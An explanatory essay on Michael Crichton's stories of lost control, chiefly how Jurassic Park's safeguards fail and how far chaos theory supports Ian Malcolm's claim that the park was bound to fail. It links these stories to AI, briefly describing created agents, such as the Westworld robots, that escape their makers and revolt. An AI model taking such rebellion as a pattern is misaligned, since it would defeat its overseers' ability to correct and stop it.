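# Jurassic Park, Westworld and Prey: stories of engineered systems escaping control, and their influence on expectations about AI

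## Michael Crichton and his stories of lost control

Michael Crichton (1942–2008) was an American novelist, screenwriter and film director who had trained as a doctor. He is best known for *Jurassic Park*, his 1990 novel about a park of cloned dinosaurs. Throughout his career he returned to the same kind of plot, in which clever people build something complicated, trust its safeguards, and lose control of it. In the film *Westworld* (1973) they build robots, and in the novel *Prey* (2002) they build a swarm of microscopic machines that learns. Both stories concern artificial agents that escape their makers' control, a prospect that AI researchers and governments now discuss as a practical matter.

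Crichton grew up on Long Island, the son of a journalist, and studied anthropology at Harvard before entering its medical school. He paid his way by writing thrillers under pseudonyms, mostly as John Lange. *A Case of Need*, his only novel as Jeffery Hudson, won the Edgar Award for the best mystery novel of 1968. He finished his medical degree in 1969 but never practised. In *For Younger Readers*, a page of answers for schoolchildren, Crichton explained that his writing had begun to support him and that he hated getting calls at night. In *Michael Crichton*, Sheff's January 1999 interview for Playboy, he added that the medicine of the 1960s treated the patient as a broken biological machine and the doctor as its technician, and that he did not want to work in that setting.

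By the time of that interview, more than 100 million copies of his books had been printed. Stengler points out in *Beyond the Techno-thriller* that in 1994 Crichton had the number one novel (*Disclosure*), film (*Jurassic Park*) and television show (the hospital drama *ER*), which no other author has managed in a single year.

### The works

*The Andromeda Strain* (1969) was the first novel Crichton published under his own name. A satellite comes down in Arizona carrying a microbe that kills almost everyone in the nearest town, and a team of scientists studies the organism in a sealed underground laboratory. A nuclear device is set to destroy the laboratory if the microbe escapes, but the scientists learn late in the story that the explosion would feed the microbe.

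In *The Terminal Man* (1972), surgeons put electrodes and a tiny computer into the brain of Harry Benson, a programmer with violent seizures, so that a pulse of pleasure will cut each seizure short. Benson learns to trigger the pulses himself, grows more violent and escapes from the hospital. A staff psychiatrist had opposed the operation. Esther Dyson, who reviewed the book for the Harvard Crimson, complained that Crichton drops the significant questions raised by its premises in order to keep the action going.

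Crichton wrote and directed *Westworld* (1973). Guests pay a thousand dollars a day to stay at a resort called Delos, where they live out fantasies of the Old West, medieval Europe or ancient Rome among lifelike robots they may shoot or sleep with. The robots begin to kill the guests, and a robot gunslinger hunts one guest through the park.

*Jurassic Park* (1990) moves the resort to an island and replaces the robots with dinosaurs, which a private company has cloned from ancient DNA. While outside experts are visiting the unopened park, an employee shuts down the computers to cover a theft, and the animals get out. According to *Michael Crichton's Jurassic Park Is a Terrible Masterpiece* (2022), the novel sold around nine million copies in the three years before Steven Spielberg's film. The 1993 film took $912 million and reached a far larger public, but it included much less of the novel's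 argument. Crichton told Sheff that a screenplay holds about forty pages of prose, so a 400-page novel loses nine-tenths of its content when it is adapted. In the sequel, *The Lost World* (1995), the company's island is closed and its dinosaurs are supposedly dead, but some have survived elsewhere.

In *Airframe* (1996), an airliner lurches violently in mid-air, killing three passengers and injuring fifty-six, and an investigator has to find out why while a television crew pursues a simpler story. In *Prey* (2002), a company in the Nevada desert lets a cloud of tiny robots escape from its plant. The cloud reproduces, learns from experience and hunts the people who try to destroy it.

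Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy adapted the last work on the list, the HBO series *Westworld* (2016–2022), from Crichton's film eight years after his death. The robots in the series slowly become aware of what the guests have been doing to them, and revolt.

### Complex systems and three kinds of lost control

A complex system is a system of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from the parts. In motorway traffic, for example, each driver does a few simple things, yet one driver who brakes a little too hard can cause a queue a mile back, among people who never saw that car. In *Complexity Science and Public Policy*, Homer-Dixon (2010) contrasted complex systems with a wind-up clock. Anyone patient enough can take a clock apart, see what each wheel does and work out what the whole will do, but this method does not work for an electrical grid or an economy.

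Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. A driver on black ice loses control for a few seconds. The steering wheel turns and the brakes grip the discs, but the car keeps sliding in the same direction. This can happen even if nothing in the car is broken, and the driver may regain control.

Crichton's favourite real example of lost control was the management of Yellowstone National Park. He described it in a lecture in Washington in November 2005, and a weblog post, *Yellowstone*, reprints the passage. In the 1890s people thought that elk were dying out, so the park managers fed them. By 1914 the park had 35,000. The elk ate the young aspen and willow, and other animals began to disappear. The rangers blamed predators and shot the wolves and cougars, which left even more elk. Beavers then disappeared because they lacked aspen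 for their dams, and without the dams the meadows dried out in summer. This is Crichton's account of the history, and he was arguing against the Park Service. It is still a good illustration, because the managers had rangers, guns and several decades, yet each correction caused another problem.

The phrase "lost control" covers quite different events, and Crichton's plots tend to mix them. In one kind of story, a machine breaks because a part wears out or was badly made. *Airframe* begins as an inquiry into this sort of failure, for which better parts and better inspection are the familiar remedies.

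In another kind of loss of control, every part does its job but the system as a whole does something nobody foresaw. The geneticists in *Jurassic Park* fill the gaps in their dinosaur DNA with DNA from amphibians. As a result, according to EBSCO's *Jurassic Park by Michael Crichton*, the dinosaurs inherit the ability of some amphibians to change sex. The swarm in *Prey* also fits this description, at least at first.

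In another kind of story, the created being refuses to obey. It understands what its makers want and does something else, which requires a mind, or something close enough to one to have its own aims. The robots in the HBO series are a clear example. The robots in the 1973 film are much harder to classify. Reactor's *The Questions Raised By 1973's Westworld Made Its Revival Inevitable* (2016) notes that the technicians suspect a kind of virus, and that the film never examines whether the virus is simply the robots becoming sentient. Viewers who remember the film as a robot uprising have settled a question that Crichton left open.

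Some episodes fit none of these categories. In *Jurassic Park*, an employee with access to the computers shuts them down and disables the safeguards, without any machine breaking, new behavior emerging or creature rebelling. These distinctions matter for AI because evidence for one kind of failure is poor evidence for another. For example, a program crashing does not suggest that programs will revolt, and developers may still be surprised by what a program does even if it never crashes.

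### What Crichton said the stories were for

When schoolchildren asked Crichton why he wrote as he did, he claimed to have no idea. He gave adults several answers over the years, not all of them consistent.

In a lecture at the Field Museum in Chicago in August 1993, which Meyerson Strategy (2016) transcribed in part, Michael Crichton said that his work had been critical of science from the start, and that he tended to write about hazardous technologies because beneficial ones often make dull stories. He thought biotechnology was changing too fast for government to act as a watchdog, and he hoped scientists would be cautious on their own account. By October 2002 he was more willing to involve governments. He told Publishers Weekly (2002) that the world would have to seriously regulate nanotechnology, the making of machines on the scale of molecules. He said that people usually "put up the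 traffic light after the fatal accident", and that a technology that copies itself might not allow a second try.

In a 1985 interview with the magazine Compute!, quoted by Reactor, Crichton blamed people rather than machines. He said that everyone remembers the robot running amok in *Westworld*, but he thought the film was as much about the scene in which the staff discuss closing the resort and decide against it because they don't believe anything will happen. On this view, technology expresses how people think, and if a car won't brake, somebody designed it badly.

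The sharpest dispute came after *Jurassic Park*, which critics, including academics, called antiscience. Some told Crichton directly that he was feeding public fear and hindering scientific progress. He told Sheff that this was "baloney". If the story put people off science, he asked, why were so many natural history museums running Jurassic Park exhibitions? The Irish Times' *Film-maker tells scientists to face up to the camera* reported that he made the same point at a 1999 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, where he compared himself to the first stage of a rocket. He said he got people interested, and it was up to others to bring them into scientific careers.

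Museum crowds are weak evidence against the complaint that the film Jurassic Park made people trust genetic engineers less. Crowds at a dinosaur exhibition show that people like dinosaurs, and a film could easily encourage that interest while also reducing trust in genetic engineers.

Crichton made a better argument in the same speech, *Making dinosaurs is merely a fantasy* (Crichton, 1999). He said that society is awash in "round-the-clock boosterism for science and technology". Promoters had promised a friendly atom, a paperless office and universal education by television, and had played down the drawbacks each time. He thought the worries had to come out somewhere, and that films and stories were a good place for them. This argument defends scary fiction as a counterweight to the boosterism, whether or not any particular story is right.

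Crichton also said that accuracy has no meaning in *Jurassic Park*, since nobody can make a dinosaur and the story is a fantasy. That position is hard to reconcile with offering the books as warnings. *Prey* opens with an introduction on the dangers of nanotechnology and closes with a reading list, so he was asking readers to take at least some of the danger as real. The novel's page on his official website, *Prey*, records his worry about self-reproducing technologies and his scorn for critics who "scare the public with absurd risks". He left readers to decide which risks were absurd. He did not believe every alarm himself, and two years later, in *State of Fear* (2004), he portrayed global warming as a threat that environmentalists inflate and fake. SF Encyclopedia's *Crichton, Michael* notes that the novel was widely attacked for misquoting genuine research.

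### The charge of hubris

Scholars have mostly taken Crichton's warnings seriously. In his doctoral dissertation, *Technological hubris and the science fiction of Michael Crichton*, Hime (2002) reads seven of the novels as an attack on hubris. In his account, greedy, imprudent or arrogant men gain control of enormously powerful technology and cause tragedies they did not intend. He groups Crichton with H. G. Wells, Aldous Huxley and George Orwell as a critic of the belief that technology by itself brings cultural progress. Stengler's reading is milder. He thinks "techno-thriller", the usual label for a thriller that centers on a technology and explains it at length, is too narrow for a writer whose constant concern was what science and technology do to people. He traces that concern to a story Crichton wrote at eighteen about a cold-hearted man running a student laboratory.

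SF Encyclopedia is less admiring. Its entry calls Crichton's vision technophobic and classes him as a horror writer, on the grounds that he rigs his plots against any rational solution and then leaves the world much as it was. This is a fair objection, because when an author arranges for every safeguard to fail, the failure isn't evidence about how safeguards work in reality.

The hubris reading fits much of what Crichton said, especially his remark about *Westworld*. If greed and arrogance sink the park, then modest and careful people could have run it safely, an implication that Hime's abstract does not draw out. The lesson would then be about whom to trust with powerful technology, and the remedy would be better managers and stricter rules. But in *Jurassic Park*, the mathematician Ian Malcolm maintains that the park would have failed under anyone because of the kind of system it is, which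 implies that some systems should be left unbuilt.

Crichton's stories raise two questions. One is whether complex systems really do escape control in the way he describes, and for the reasons his characters give. The other is whether the stories change what people expect of AI. Crichton had doubts about that kind of influence. Harvard Gazette's *Crichton informative and candid at HMS* (2002) reports that he told medical students that films do not lead the way in major social ideas. He said the media can drive a nail the last quarter-inch, but somebody else has to put it in the board.

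## How the safeguards fail in Jurassic Park

In the novel, the biotechnology company InGen builds Jurassic Park on Isla Nublar, an island off the west coast of Costa Rica. InGen's chief geneticist, Henry Wu, has cloned fifteen species of prehistoric animal. Strange animal attacks in the region have unsettled the investors, so the company's founder, John Hammond, invites consultants to spend a weekend on the island and endorse the park before it opens. They include the paleontologist Alan Grant, the paleobotanist Ellie Sattler, the mathematician Ian Malcolm and the investors' lawyer, Donald Gennaro.

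The staff are proud of their precautions, which look thorough on paper. An escaping animal would have to cross a moat, a fence and an ocean without setting off an alarm, and even then it could not breed or survive for long. Crichton describes each precaution in enough detail for a reader to work out the assumptions it depends on.

| Safeguard | What the staff assume | How the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
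| The island | No animal can cross the sea | Supply ships sail to the mainland, and young raptors stow away on one |
| Moats 12 to 30 feet deep and 12-foot electric fences | The current stays on, or animals that have felt a shock keep away without it | The current goes off twice, and large predators get out both times |
| An all-female population | Females stay female | Wu filled gaps in the DNA with frog DNA, and some animals change sex |
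| Dependence on lysine, a nutrient | Only the park's tablets supply enough of it | Beans, soy and chickens contain plenty |
| Motion sensors and an automatic count | The number of animals can only fall | The animals breed, and the count stops at the expected number |
| Automation with a very small staff | The system keeps running, and somebody who understands it is on hand | The programmer sabotages it, and one tired engineer has to repair it |

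### Fences, females and lysine

The electric fences work partly because the animals remember being shocked. When the current fails, the chief engineer, John Arnold, reasons that most of the animals have already had a shock and probably won't test the wire again. He already had some reason not to rely on this, because a velociraptor, a fast and clever pack hunter, had escaped during construction and killed two workers before the staff recaptured it. The staff then tried radio collars, which the raptors chewed off. In *Cautionary Tale*, Liptak highlights the conversation in which Arnold reminds Hammond of this and calls the park "inherently dangerous", and Hammond asks whose side he is on.

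Wu made every animal female so that none could breed in the wild. This precaution failed because the amphibian DNA in the dinosaurs came from frogs, some of which change sex when all the animals around them are the same sex. Wu could hardly have predicted from the genes alone that his dinosaurs would do the same. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' study guide *Jurassic Park*, he admits to himself that nobody can look at a DNA sequence and predict behavior. He works by trial and error, changing something and waiting to see whether the animals behave better, and he gives each revision a version number, like software.

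Wu designed the lysine dependence to keep escaped animals from surviving. Lysine is one of the amino acids from which bodies build proteins, and Wu inserted a gene that stops the animals from making it. He tells the visitors that without the park's tablets, the animals would fall into a coma within twelve hours and die. In the epilogue, unknown animals travel in a straight line from the Costa Rican coast into the mountains, eating agama beans and soy, both rich in lysine. The gene made no difference, because no vertebrate can make its own lysine anyway. People get theirs from food, and so do crocodiles and birds, the dinosaurs' closest living relatives.

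Biologists use this kind of safeguard on real bacteria. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* compares it with the novel's dinosaurs and traces it to the earliest days of gene cloning, when researchers developed a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could not live without two supplied nutrients. Kato (2015), in *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid*, opens with Crichton's dinosaurs, then describes bacteria that escaped in much the same way. One strain needed thymine or thymidine and survived outdoors because alfalfa roots release them. Another was supposed to die without the amino acid proline but multiplied around maize plants, which secrete it.

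Kato avoided the weakness in Wu's plan by making *E. coli* depend on an amino acid that does not occur in nature. Without it, the number of living cells halved about every 49 minutes. Even so, mutations produced about one cell that could survive without the amino acid for every 71,000 cell divisions, which is a high rate for an organism that divides within the hour.

### A count that could detect only losses

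Motion sensors cover 92 percent of the island and update each animal's position every thirty seconds. They work poorly near the river and do not register animals that keep still. The computer also counts the animals by species every fifteen minutes, using a separate procedure. Arnold tells the visitors that the computer "can't make a mistake" because it compares data gathered in two ways, and that it would report a missing animal within five minutes.

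Malcolm asks whether anyone has tested the system. Arnold says that they have, in a way, because a few animals have died and the computer raised an alert each time. Those deaths showed that the system could detect a loss, but nobody had tested it with an extra animal because everyone believed there could not be one.

Grant finds a fragment of eggshell in the park, and Hammond insists that it came from a bird. Over the radio, Malcolm suggests checking with the computer's animal count. Arnold runs the count with the usual expected total of 238, and the computer finds 238. Malcolm asks him to search for 239 animals, and it finds 239. He then asks for 300, and it finds only 292. LitCharts gives the last figure as 283, but Jurassic-Pedia's *Computer Tally (C/N)* gives 292, and the species figures also add up to 292.

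Hammond suspects a bug. Dennis Nedry, who wrote the software, explains that he let the user enter an expected number in order to speed up the count. The program stops searching once it reaches that number. If *N* is the number of animals present and *E* the number expected, the program reports whichever is smaller:

reported count = min(*N*, *E*)

The park's counting program raises an alarm only if the reported count is less than the expected number. With that number set at 238, the screen shows 238 whether the island holds 238 animals, 292 or 2,000.

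All the extra animals belong to five species. The figures for animals found match the populations listed in iiab.live's *Jurassic Park (novel)*.

| Species | Expected | Found | Surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Velociraptors | 8 | 37 | 29 |
| Procompsognathids ("compys", scavengers about the size of chickens) | 49 | 65 | 16 |
| Othnielia | 16 | 23 | 7 |
| Maiasaurs | 21 | 22 | 1 |
| Hypsilophodonts | 33 | 34 | 1 |
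| The ten other species | 111 | 111 | 0 |
| Total | 238 | 292 | 54 |

Grant infers from these numbers that there are seven nesting sites, two each for the raptors and the compys and one for each of the other three species. He suspects that so few young of the larger plant-eaters survive because loose raptors and compys eat them.

The staff had designed the count to detect escapes, but by the weekend of the visit the surplus also kept it from detecting escapes by raptors, the species they feared most. With 37 raptors on the island and only eight expected, 29 could swim away, die or board a ship before the count fell short. Counting in two ways did not help, because Arnold used both methods to look for missing animals.

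Malcolm had noticed another clue before the egg turned up. During the tour of the control room, he asked to see other data on the animals, and Arnold showed him a graph of the compys' heights. It was a smooth bell curve, and Arnold saw nothing odd in it because populations of wild animals often look like that. But InGen had released the compys in three batches. Animals of the same age are roughly the same size, so the graph should have had three peaks with dips between them. In a breeding population, young are born at other times and fill in the dips.

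The graph suggests that the compys were breeding but does not prove it. If they reached full size quickly, all three batches would soon be equally tall, and their peaks would merge without any births. Malcolm's complaint holds either way, because the staff were reassured by a graph that did not fit their own account of the island. They did the same when the island's rodents, once plentiful, became scarce. Wu admits that nobody looked into why. Raptors hunting at night had probably been eating them.

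### How the park collapses

Late in the project, InGen demanded extensive changes to Nedry's software, refused to pay for them, and pressured him until he gave in. Nedry had already written secret entrances into the code, partly in case the system ever locked up and partly, according to LitCharts, to feed his ego. After the contract dispute, he kept them as a kind of insurance. When Lewis Dodgson of Biosyn, a rival company, offers to buy stolen dinosaur embryos, Nedry already resents InGen and has a way into its system.

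Hammond is in a hurry, and he treats objections as disloyalty. When Arnold lists the park's faults, Hammond replies that if the engineering is right "the animals will fall into place". Before construction, InGen had commissioned a report from Malcolm, who argued on mathematical grounds that the park would be unstable. Arnold tells Gennaro that the company disagreed with the report and ignored it.

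On the evening of the tour, Nedry starts a data transfer that ties up every telephone line, internal and external. He then uses his secret entrance to switch off the security systems, which unlocks the doors he needs but also cuts the power around the edge of the island and shuts off the fences. The electric tour cars, which draw their current from a track in the road, stop beside the tyrannosaur's enclosure with Grant, Malcolm, Hammond's two grandchildren and the park's publicist, Ed Regis, inside. A few minutes earlier, the passengers had spotted young raptors on the departing supply ship. They have eighteen hours to warn the mainland but no way to contact it.

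Nedry takes embryos of all fifteen species and drives off in the last petrol-powered Jeep, which contains the warden's rocket launcher. He loses his way in a tropical storm, and a dilophosaur, a venomous predator, kills him before he can return and undo his sabotage. The storm does little damage to the control system, but it turns the brief outage Nedry planned into one that lasts for hours. It may also cause the radio interference. Meanwhile, the tyrannosaur gets through its dead fence, kills Regis and badly injures Malcolm. Grant escapes into the park with the children.

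During the night Arnold finds the command that reverses the sabotage. The lights and sensors come back, and the computer identifies three stretches of fence that need repair. The staff now have a fair chance of recovering the park, but the phones are still jammed. Malcolm needs surgery, and there is no doctor among the park's tiny staff. At dawn, after Arnold has been awake all night, Wu suggests restarting everything to clear the fault. Arnold dislikes the idea but agrees.

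Arnold turns off the safety systems, shuts the park down, waits thirty seconds and tries to restart it, but nothing happens. The computers come up only after he remembers to switch the safety systems back on. LitCharts explains that the designers never expected anyone to turn the system off, so it has no automatic restart and somebody has to do each step by hand. Arnold overlooks the main generator, so the park is running on auxiliary power, which supplies the control room but not the fences.

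For five hours after the restart, nobody notices that the fences have no current. The screens and sensors work, and the staff watch the tyrannosaur hunt, find Nedry's body and eventually tranquilize the tyrannosaur. Arnold is congratulating himself when Gennaro, the lawyer, asks about a blinking sign, which Shmoop's *Jurassic Park Fifth Iteration Summary* describes as the warning that auxiliary power is low. The power then fails altogether, and Wu learns from a printout that the fences have been off since the restart.

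The raptors are already out. One of them kills Arnold on his way to start the main generator, and another attacks Gennaro when he tries to do the same. Grant, back from the park with the children, finally starts it. Hammond's grandson Tim then has to work the control system because, according to SparkNotes, none of the surviving adults knows how to use the computers. He does so in time to save the people trapped in the lodge, and the survivors reach the supply ship shortly before it docks.

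### Complexity, malice and poor management

Nedry's sabotage is the only malicious step in the sequence, and it kills people, but the staff had already lost control of the animals. The raptors were breeding, the staff could no longer detect an escape by counting the animals, and small dinosaurs were biting people on the mainland. If Nedry had been loyal and well paid, the visitors would have been much safer that weekend, but the population would have kept growing.

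Complexity is the best explanation for the breeding. Making the animals female and patching their damaged DNA with DNA from a living species were both sensible measures that worked as Wu intended, but together they produced animals that could change sex. The restart was somewhat similar, since it was meant to fix jammed telephones but released raptors through a chain of connections that nobody in the room had in mind. The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents of roughly this sort "normal", meaning that a system's design makes them likely sooner or later.

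Poor management explains most of the remaining failures. Somebody approved an animal count with an upper limit. Nobody investigated the missing rodents, searched the supply ships properly or hired a doctor. InGen mistreated the one person who understood its software and gave him unsupervised access to all of it. Nobody had rehearsed a restart, and the engineer who carried it out had not slept. These failures had ordinary remedies that would have cost little compared with the park itself. An uncapped count would have exposed the breeding months earlier, and with a checklist the engineer would probably have noticed that the main generator was still off.

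The park's collapse is weaker evidence than Malcolm thinks for his view that it was bound to fail whoever ran it. Crichton gives the park such careless owners that a reader cannot tell how long a well-run one would have lasted. The frog DNA is the strongest evidence for Malcolm's view, because better managers might well have chosen to use it too.

### What the film keeps, drops and adds

Steven Spielberg's 1993 film keeps the island, the frog DNA, the all-female population, Nedry's theft, the storm and the stranded cars. It also keeps the restart but simplifies it. The staff deliberately cut the power, which trips the circuit breakers for the rest of the park, including the raptor pen. Arnold leaves to reset them and does not come back. Sattler and the park's warden go after him and discover on the way that the shutdown has let the raptors out. Sattler reaches the shed and turns the power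 back on. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Control Room Power Board* objects that the pen should have had its own circuit, so that a power fault affecting the freezers could not also free the raptors.

The film leaves out the novel's five hours of false security and the animal count. Instead, Grant comes across hatched eggs and realizes that the dinosaurs are breeding. No raptors stow away on a ship, and no animals reach the mainland. The lysine dependence is mentioned only in passing. Film audiences see a park that works until a thief switches it off, whereas the novel's park had been failing for a long time while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

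Engineers who write about the film tend to treat it as a story about an insider. The Chemical Engineer's *Risks of Cyber-attacks are Closer Than They Appear* observes that Hammond spent freely on moats, fences and sensors but ignored the less visible threat from his own programmer, Nedry. In the trade publication IT Brew, security specialist Stanislav Kazanov says that Nedry should have had access only to what his job required, and that other people should have reviewed his code. He also criticizes the fences for failing "open", meaning that they switch off by default in a shutdown. This criticism applies equally to the novel. Designers can often choose how a device fails (a lift's brakes, for instance, grip when the power goes), but an electric fence needs a backup supply to keep working.

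The film treats Hammond more kindly than the novel does. In the novel he is still planning another park, with frozen embryos he keeps in California, when a pack of compys kills him. In the film he is a fond grandfather who gives up the idea and leaves by helicopter. TV Tropes' *Jurassic Park* compares two quiet scenes with ice cream. In the novel, Hammond eats it with Wu and explains that he would never go into medicine, because governments hold down the price of drugs. The film's Hammond sits with Sattler and talks wistfully about wanting to show people something real. The film also changes who survives. It kills Gennaro and the warden, Robert Muldoon, who both survive the novel, and spares Malcolm, who dies in the novel (though Crichton revived him for the sequel). It also gives Tim's skill with computers to his sister, Lex.

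The story's most famous line comes from the film. Over lunch, before anything has gone wrong, Malcolm tells Hammond that his scientists were so preoccupied with whether they could that they "didn't stop to think if they should". The novel has a longer version much later, when Malcolm is in bed, injured and full of morphine, talking to Sattler about scientists in general. He says they ask whether they can do something and never whether they should, because they believe that discovery is inevitable and that someone else will do it if they don't, so each tries to be first. The film's line leaves out this reasoning about competition.

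## Ian Malcolm's argument and what chaos theory supports

Ian Malcolm condemns the park before he has seen a dinosaur. On the flight to Costa Rica he tells the other consultants that Hammond's island is unworkable, calls it "an accident waiting to happen", and gets out the report he wrote for InGen to back this up. Malcolm works in chaos theory, the branch of mathematics that studies systems whose behavior looks random even though fixed rules produce it. He argues in scattered speeches, but his case comes to this:

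1. The park is a nonlinear system, meaning that its effects are not proportional to their causes.
2. Nobody can predict a nonlinear system for long, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.
3. Nobody can control what they cannot predict.
4. So the park will fail, whoever runs it.

On the plane, Malcolm compares cannon shells with the weather (quoted in LitCharts' *Dr. Ian Malcolm Character Analysis*). Two shells fired in almost the same way land in almost the same place, but two weather systems that start almost alike soon differ completely, and one brings "thunderstorms instead of sunshine". In another speech, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Michael Crichton Quotes*, he says that mathematicians treated prediction as a matter of keeping track of enough things until chaos theory showed that some phenomena are "inherently unpredictable". Later, lying injured in the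 lodge, he extends the argument to science as a whole, saying that it has promised total control since Newton and Descartes and that this promise failed in the twentieth century.

Crichton took the mathematics from popular books, above all James Gleick's *Chaos* (1987), which introduced the subject to the general public. According to Slant Magazine's *Jurassic Park as a Means of Discussing Fractals*, his acknowledgments name Gleick and the mathematician Ivar Ekeland, and Jeff Goldblum talked to both men before playing Malcolm in the film. Another source for the character was the physicist Heinz Pagels, who Crichton said "provoked" him, according to Linda Hall Library's *Ian Malcolm* (2024). Pagels published a book on the sciences of complexity in 1988. Chaos and complexity are different subjects, and much of what is wrong with Malcolm's argument comes from confusing them.

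### Two populations that start almost alike

Mathematicians usually introduce chaos with the logistic map, a rule that turns one number into the next:

x(n+1) = r x(n) (1 − x(n))

Ecologists use it as a simple model of an animal population. The population in generation *n* is x(n), on a scale from 0 to 1, and *r* sets how fast the animals breed. The factor (1 − x(n)) represents crowding, which holds the population down when it gets large.

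The rule is nonlinear for every value of *r* above zero, but it is not always hard to predict. Clader (2014), in *Did chaos cause mayhem in Jurassic Park?*, sets *r* at 2 and starts from 0.25. The next values are 0.375, 0.469 and 0.498, and they keep approaching 0.5. Almost any other starting value also leads to 0.5, so an error in measuring the first generation soon stops mattering. Nonlinear systems are therefore not always unpredictable, as Malcolm assumes. His cannon shells are also a poor example of linear dynamics, because air resistance makes a real shell's flight nonlinear, though gunners can still predict it well enough to hit their targets.

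As *r* rises above 3, the population alternates between a high value and a low one, then cycles among four values, then eight, and becomes chaotic at about 3.57. Regular cycles return for some higher values of *r*, but at *r* = 4 the map is fully chaotic. The table shows two populations whose starting values differ by one ten-thousandth of the full scale. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded values.

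| Step | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.3001 | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8402 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5372 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9945 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0860 | 0.0020 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.3143 | 0.0065 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.8621 | 0.0095 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.0278 |
| 9 | 0.9890 | 0.9976 | 0.0086 |
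| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 | 0.0338 |
| 11 | 0.1661 | 0.0381 | 0.1281 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.4077 |

For eight or nine generations, either population is a good guide to the size of the other. By the twelfth, one is nearly four times the size of the other. This is sensitive dependence, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow into large differences later. Chance plays no part, since starting from exactly 0.3 always produces the first column. But nobody can measure a real population, or a real atmosphere, exactly. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz ran into this problem in the early 1960s, when very small changes to the input of his computer weather model led to completely different forecasts.

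### What better measurement buys

The gap in the table does not grow at every step. It shrinks at steps 3 and 9, because both populations had just been near 0.5, where the curve of the rule is almost flat and pushes neighboring values together. What matters over a long run is the average, and mathematicians measure it with the Lyapunov exponent, written λ. At each step, a small gap grows or shrinks by a factor equal to the slope of the rule at that point, ignoring its sign. The exponent is the average of the logarithms of those factors:

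λ = long-run average of ln |r(1 − 2x(n))|

While the gap stays small, its size after *n* steps is roughly the starting gap times e^(λn). A negative λ means errors shrink, and a positive λ usually indicates chaos. For the logistic map at *r* = 4, λ is ln 2, or about 0.693, so an error doubles at each step on average. In the table, the gap grew by a factor of about 4,077, close to the 4,096 that twelve doublings would produce.

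Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of 0.1 and knows the starting value to within 0.0001. The error can grow a thousandfold before it passes that limit, which takes about ten doublings. If the error doubles at each step, the forecast is good for about ten steps. An instrument a thousand times more precise extends the forecast to about twenty steps, and one a million times more precise than the original extends it to only about thirty.

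This supports much of what Malcolm says. Hammond's staff assume that enough sensors and computing power will let them stay ahead of the animals, but in a chaotic system even large improvements in measurement extend the forecast only a little.

How soon the forecast fails in days or years depends on the length of the system's own time steps, which can be long. Malcolm suggests on the plane that even simple movements become unpredictable within seconds in real conditions, but astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead even though the motions of the planets are chaotic. If one step for a dinosaur population is a breeding season, ten steps would give a competent manager plenty of warning. Crichton never has Malcolm work out the rate for the park, so the reader cannot tell whether InGen's forecasts should have failed in a week or in thirty years.

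A forecaster who cannot predict a chaotic system's exact course can still predict its overall pattern. At *r* = 4, for example, the population never leaves the range from 0 to 1, and from almost any start it spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. Climate scientists likewise describe the usual weather in July even though they cannot forecast each day. Malcolm recognizes such patterns too. According to LitCharts, when Gennaro takes chaos to mean that everything is random, Malcolm corrects him and says that complex systems often have an "underlying order".

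### The engineer's reply

In the novel, Arnold, who once worked on missiles, makes the case against Malcolm. He explains to Gennaro that Malcolm models complex systems on a computer, and he compares such a system to a bead of water on the back of his hand. Nobody can say which way the bead will run, but it has to follow the surface of the hand until it drops off. According to LitCharts, Malcolm adds that his models tend to have "a ledge" where the drop suddenly speeds up and the system may collapse, which he calls the Malcolm Effect.

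Arnold thinks Malcolm has mistaken a living system for a machine. A missile that is slightly unstable at launch will wobble more and more until it is lost, but Arnold says the same small wobbles in a living system are a sign of health.

Arnold is partly right, because many systems absorb small disturbances and Malcolm talks as if none did. But whether a disturbance dies away depends on the system's particular numbers, which neither man gives, and not on whether the system is a machine or a living thing. A car's suspension damps out bumps. The logistic map, which models a living population, absorbs small disturbances at *r* = 2 but turns tiny ones into huge ones at *r* = 4. Arnold's final proof is that the park will be back online within the hour. That would show that he can restart the computers, but not how the animals will behave over the next ten years.

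### Controlling a system without predicting it

Malcolm's weakest claim is that nobody can control what they cannot predict. A zookeeper cannot predict where a lion will be standing at three o'clock, but can contain it with a wall higher than lions can jump. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting who will open the door, because it repeatedly measures the temperature and corrects it.

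*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990), published in March of the year Crichton's novel came out, showed that small corrections can control a chaotic system, even though any error in a correction will grow. The method relies on the infinitely many regular paths that exist among a chaotic system's irregular ones. In the logistic map at *r* = 4, a population of exactly 0.75 stays at 0.75 forever, and one of about 0.905 alternates with one of about 0.345. These paths are unstable, so a population that starts very slightly off one soon moves away from it. The controller picks a useful path, waits until the system happens to pass close to it, and then makes a small change to an adjustable setting so that the next step lands back on the path.

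The logistic map shows how this works in a single dimension. The map is chaotic when *r* is 3.9. At that setting, a population of 1 − 1/*r*, or about 0.744, stays the same from one step to the next and is called a fixed point. The slope of the map there is 2 − *r*, or −1.9, so a small deviation from the fixed point switches sides and nearly doubles at each step.

Now suppose that the population has wandered to 0.01 above the fixed point. If nobody intervenes, it will next be about 0.019 below. Changing *r* by an amount Δr for one step moves the next value by about 0.744 × 0.256 × Δr, or 0.19 Δr. The controller wants the two effects to cancel:

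−1.9 × 0.01 + 0.19 × Δr = 0, which gives Δr ≈ 0.1

So the controller raises *r* from 3.9 to 4.0 for one generation. The population comes out at 0.7428, within 0.001 of the fixed point, instead of 0.7242. It misses slightly because the calculation treats a curve as a straight line. The next correction sets *r* about 0.008 below 3.9 and brings the deviation below 0.00001. After that, the controller holds the chaotic population steady with adjustments too small to notice.

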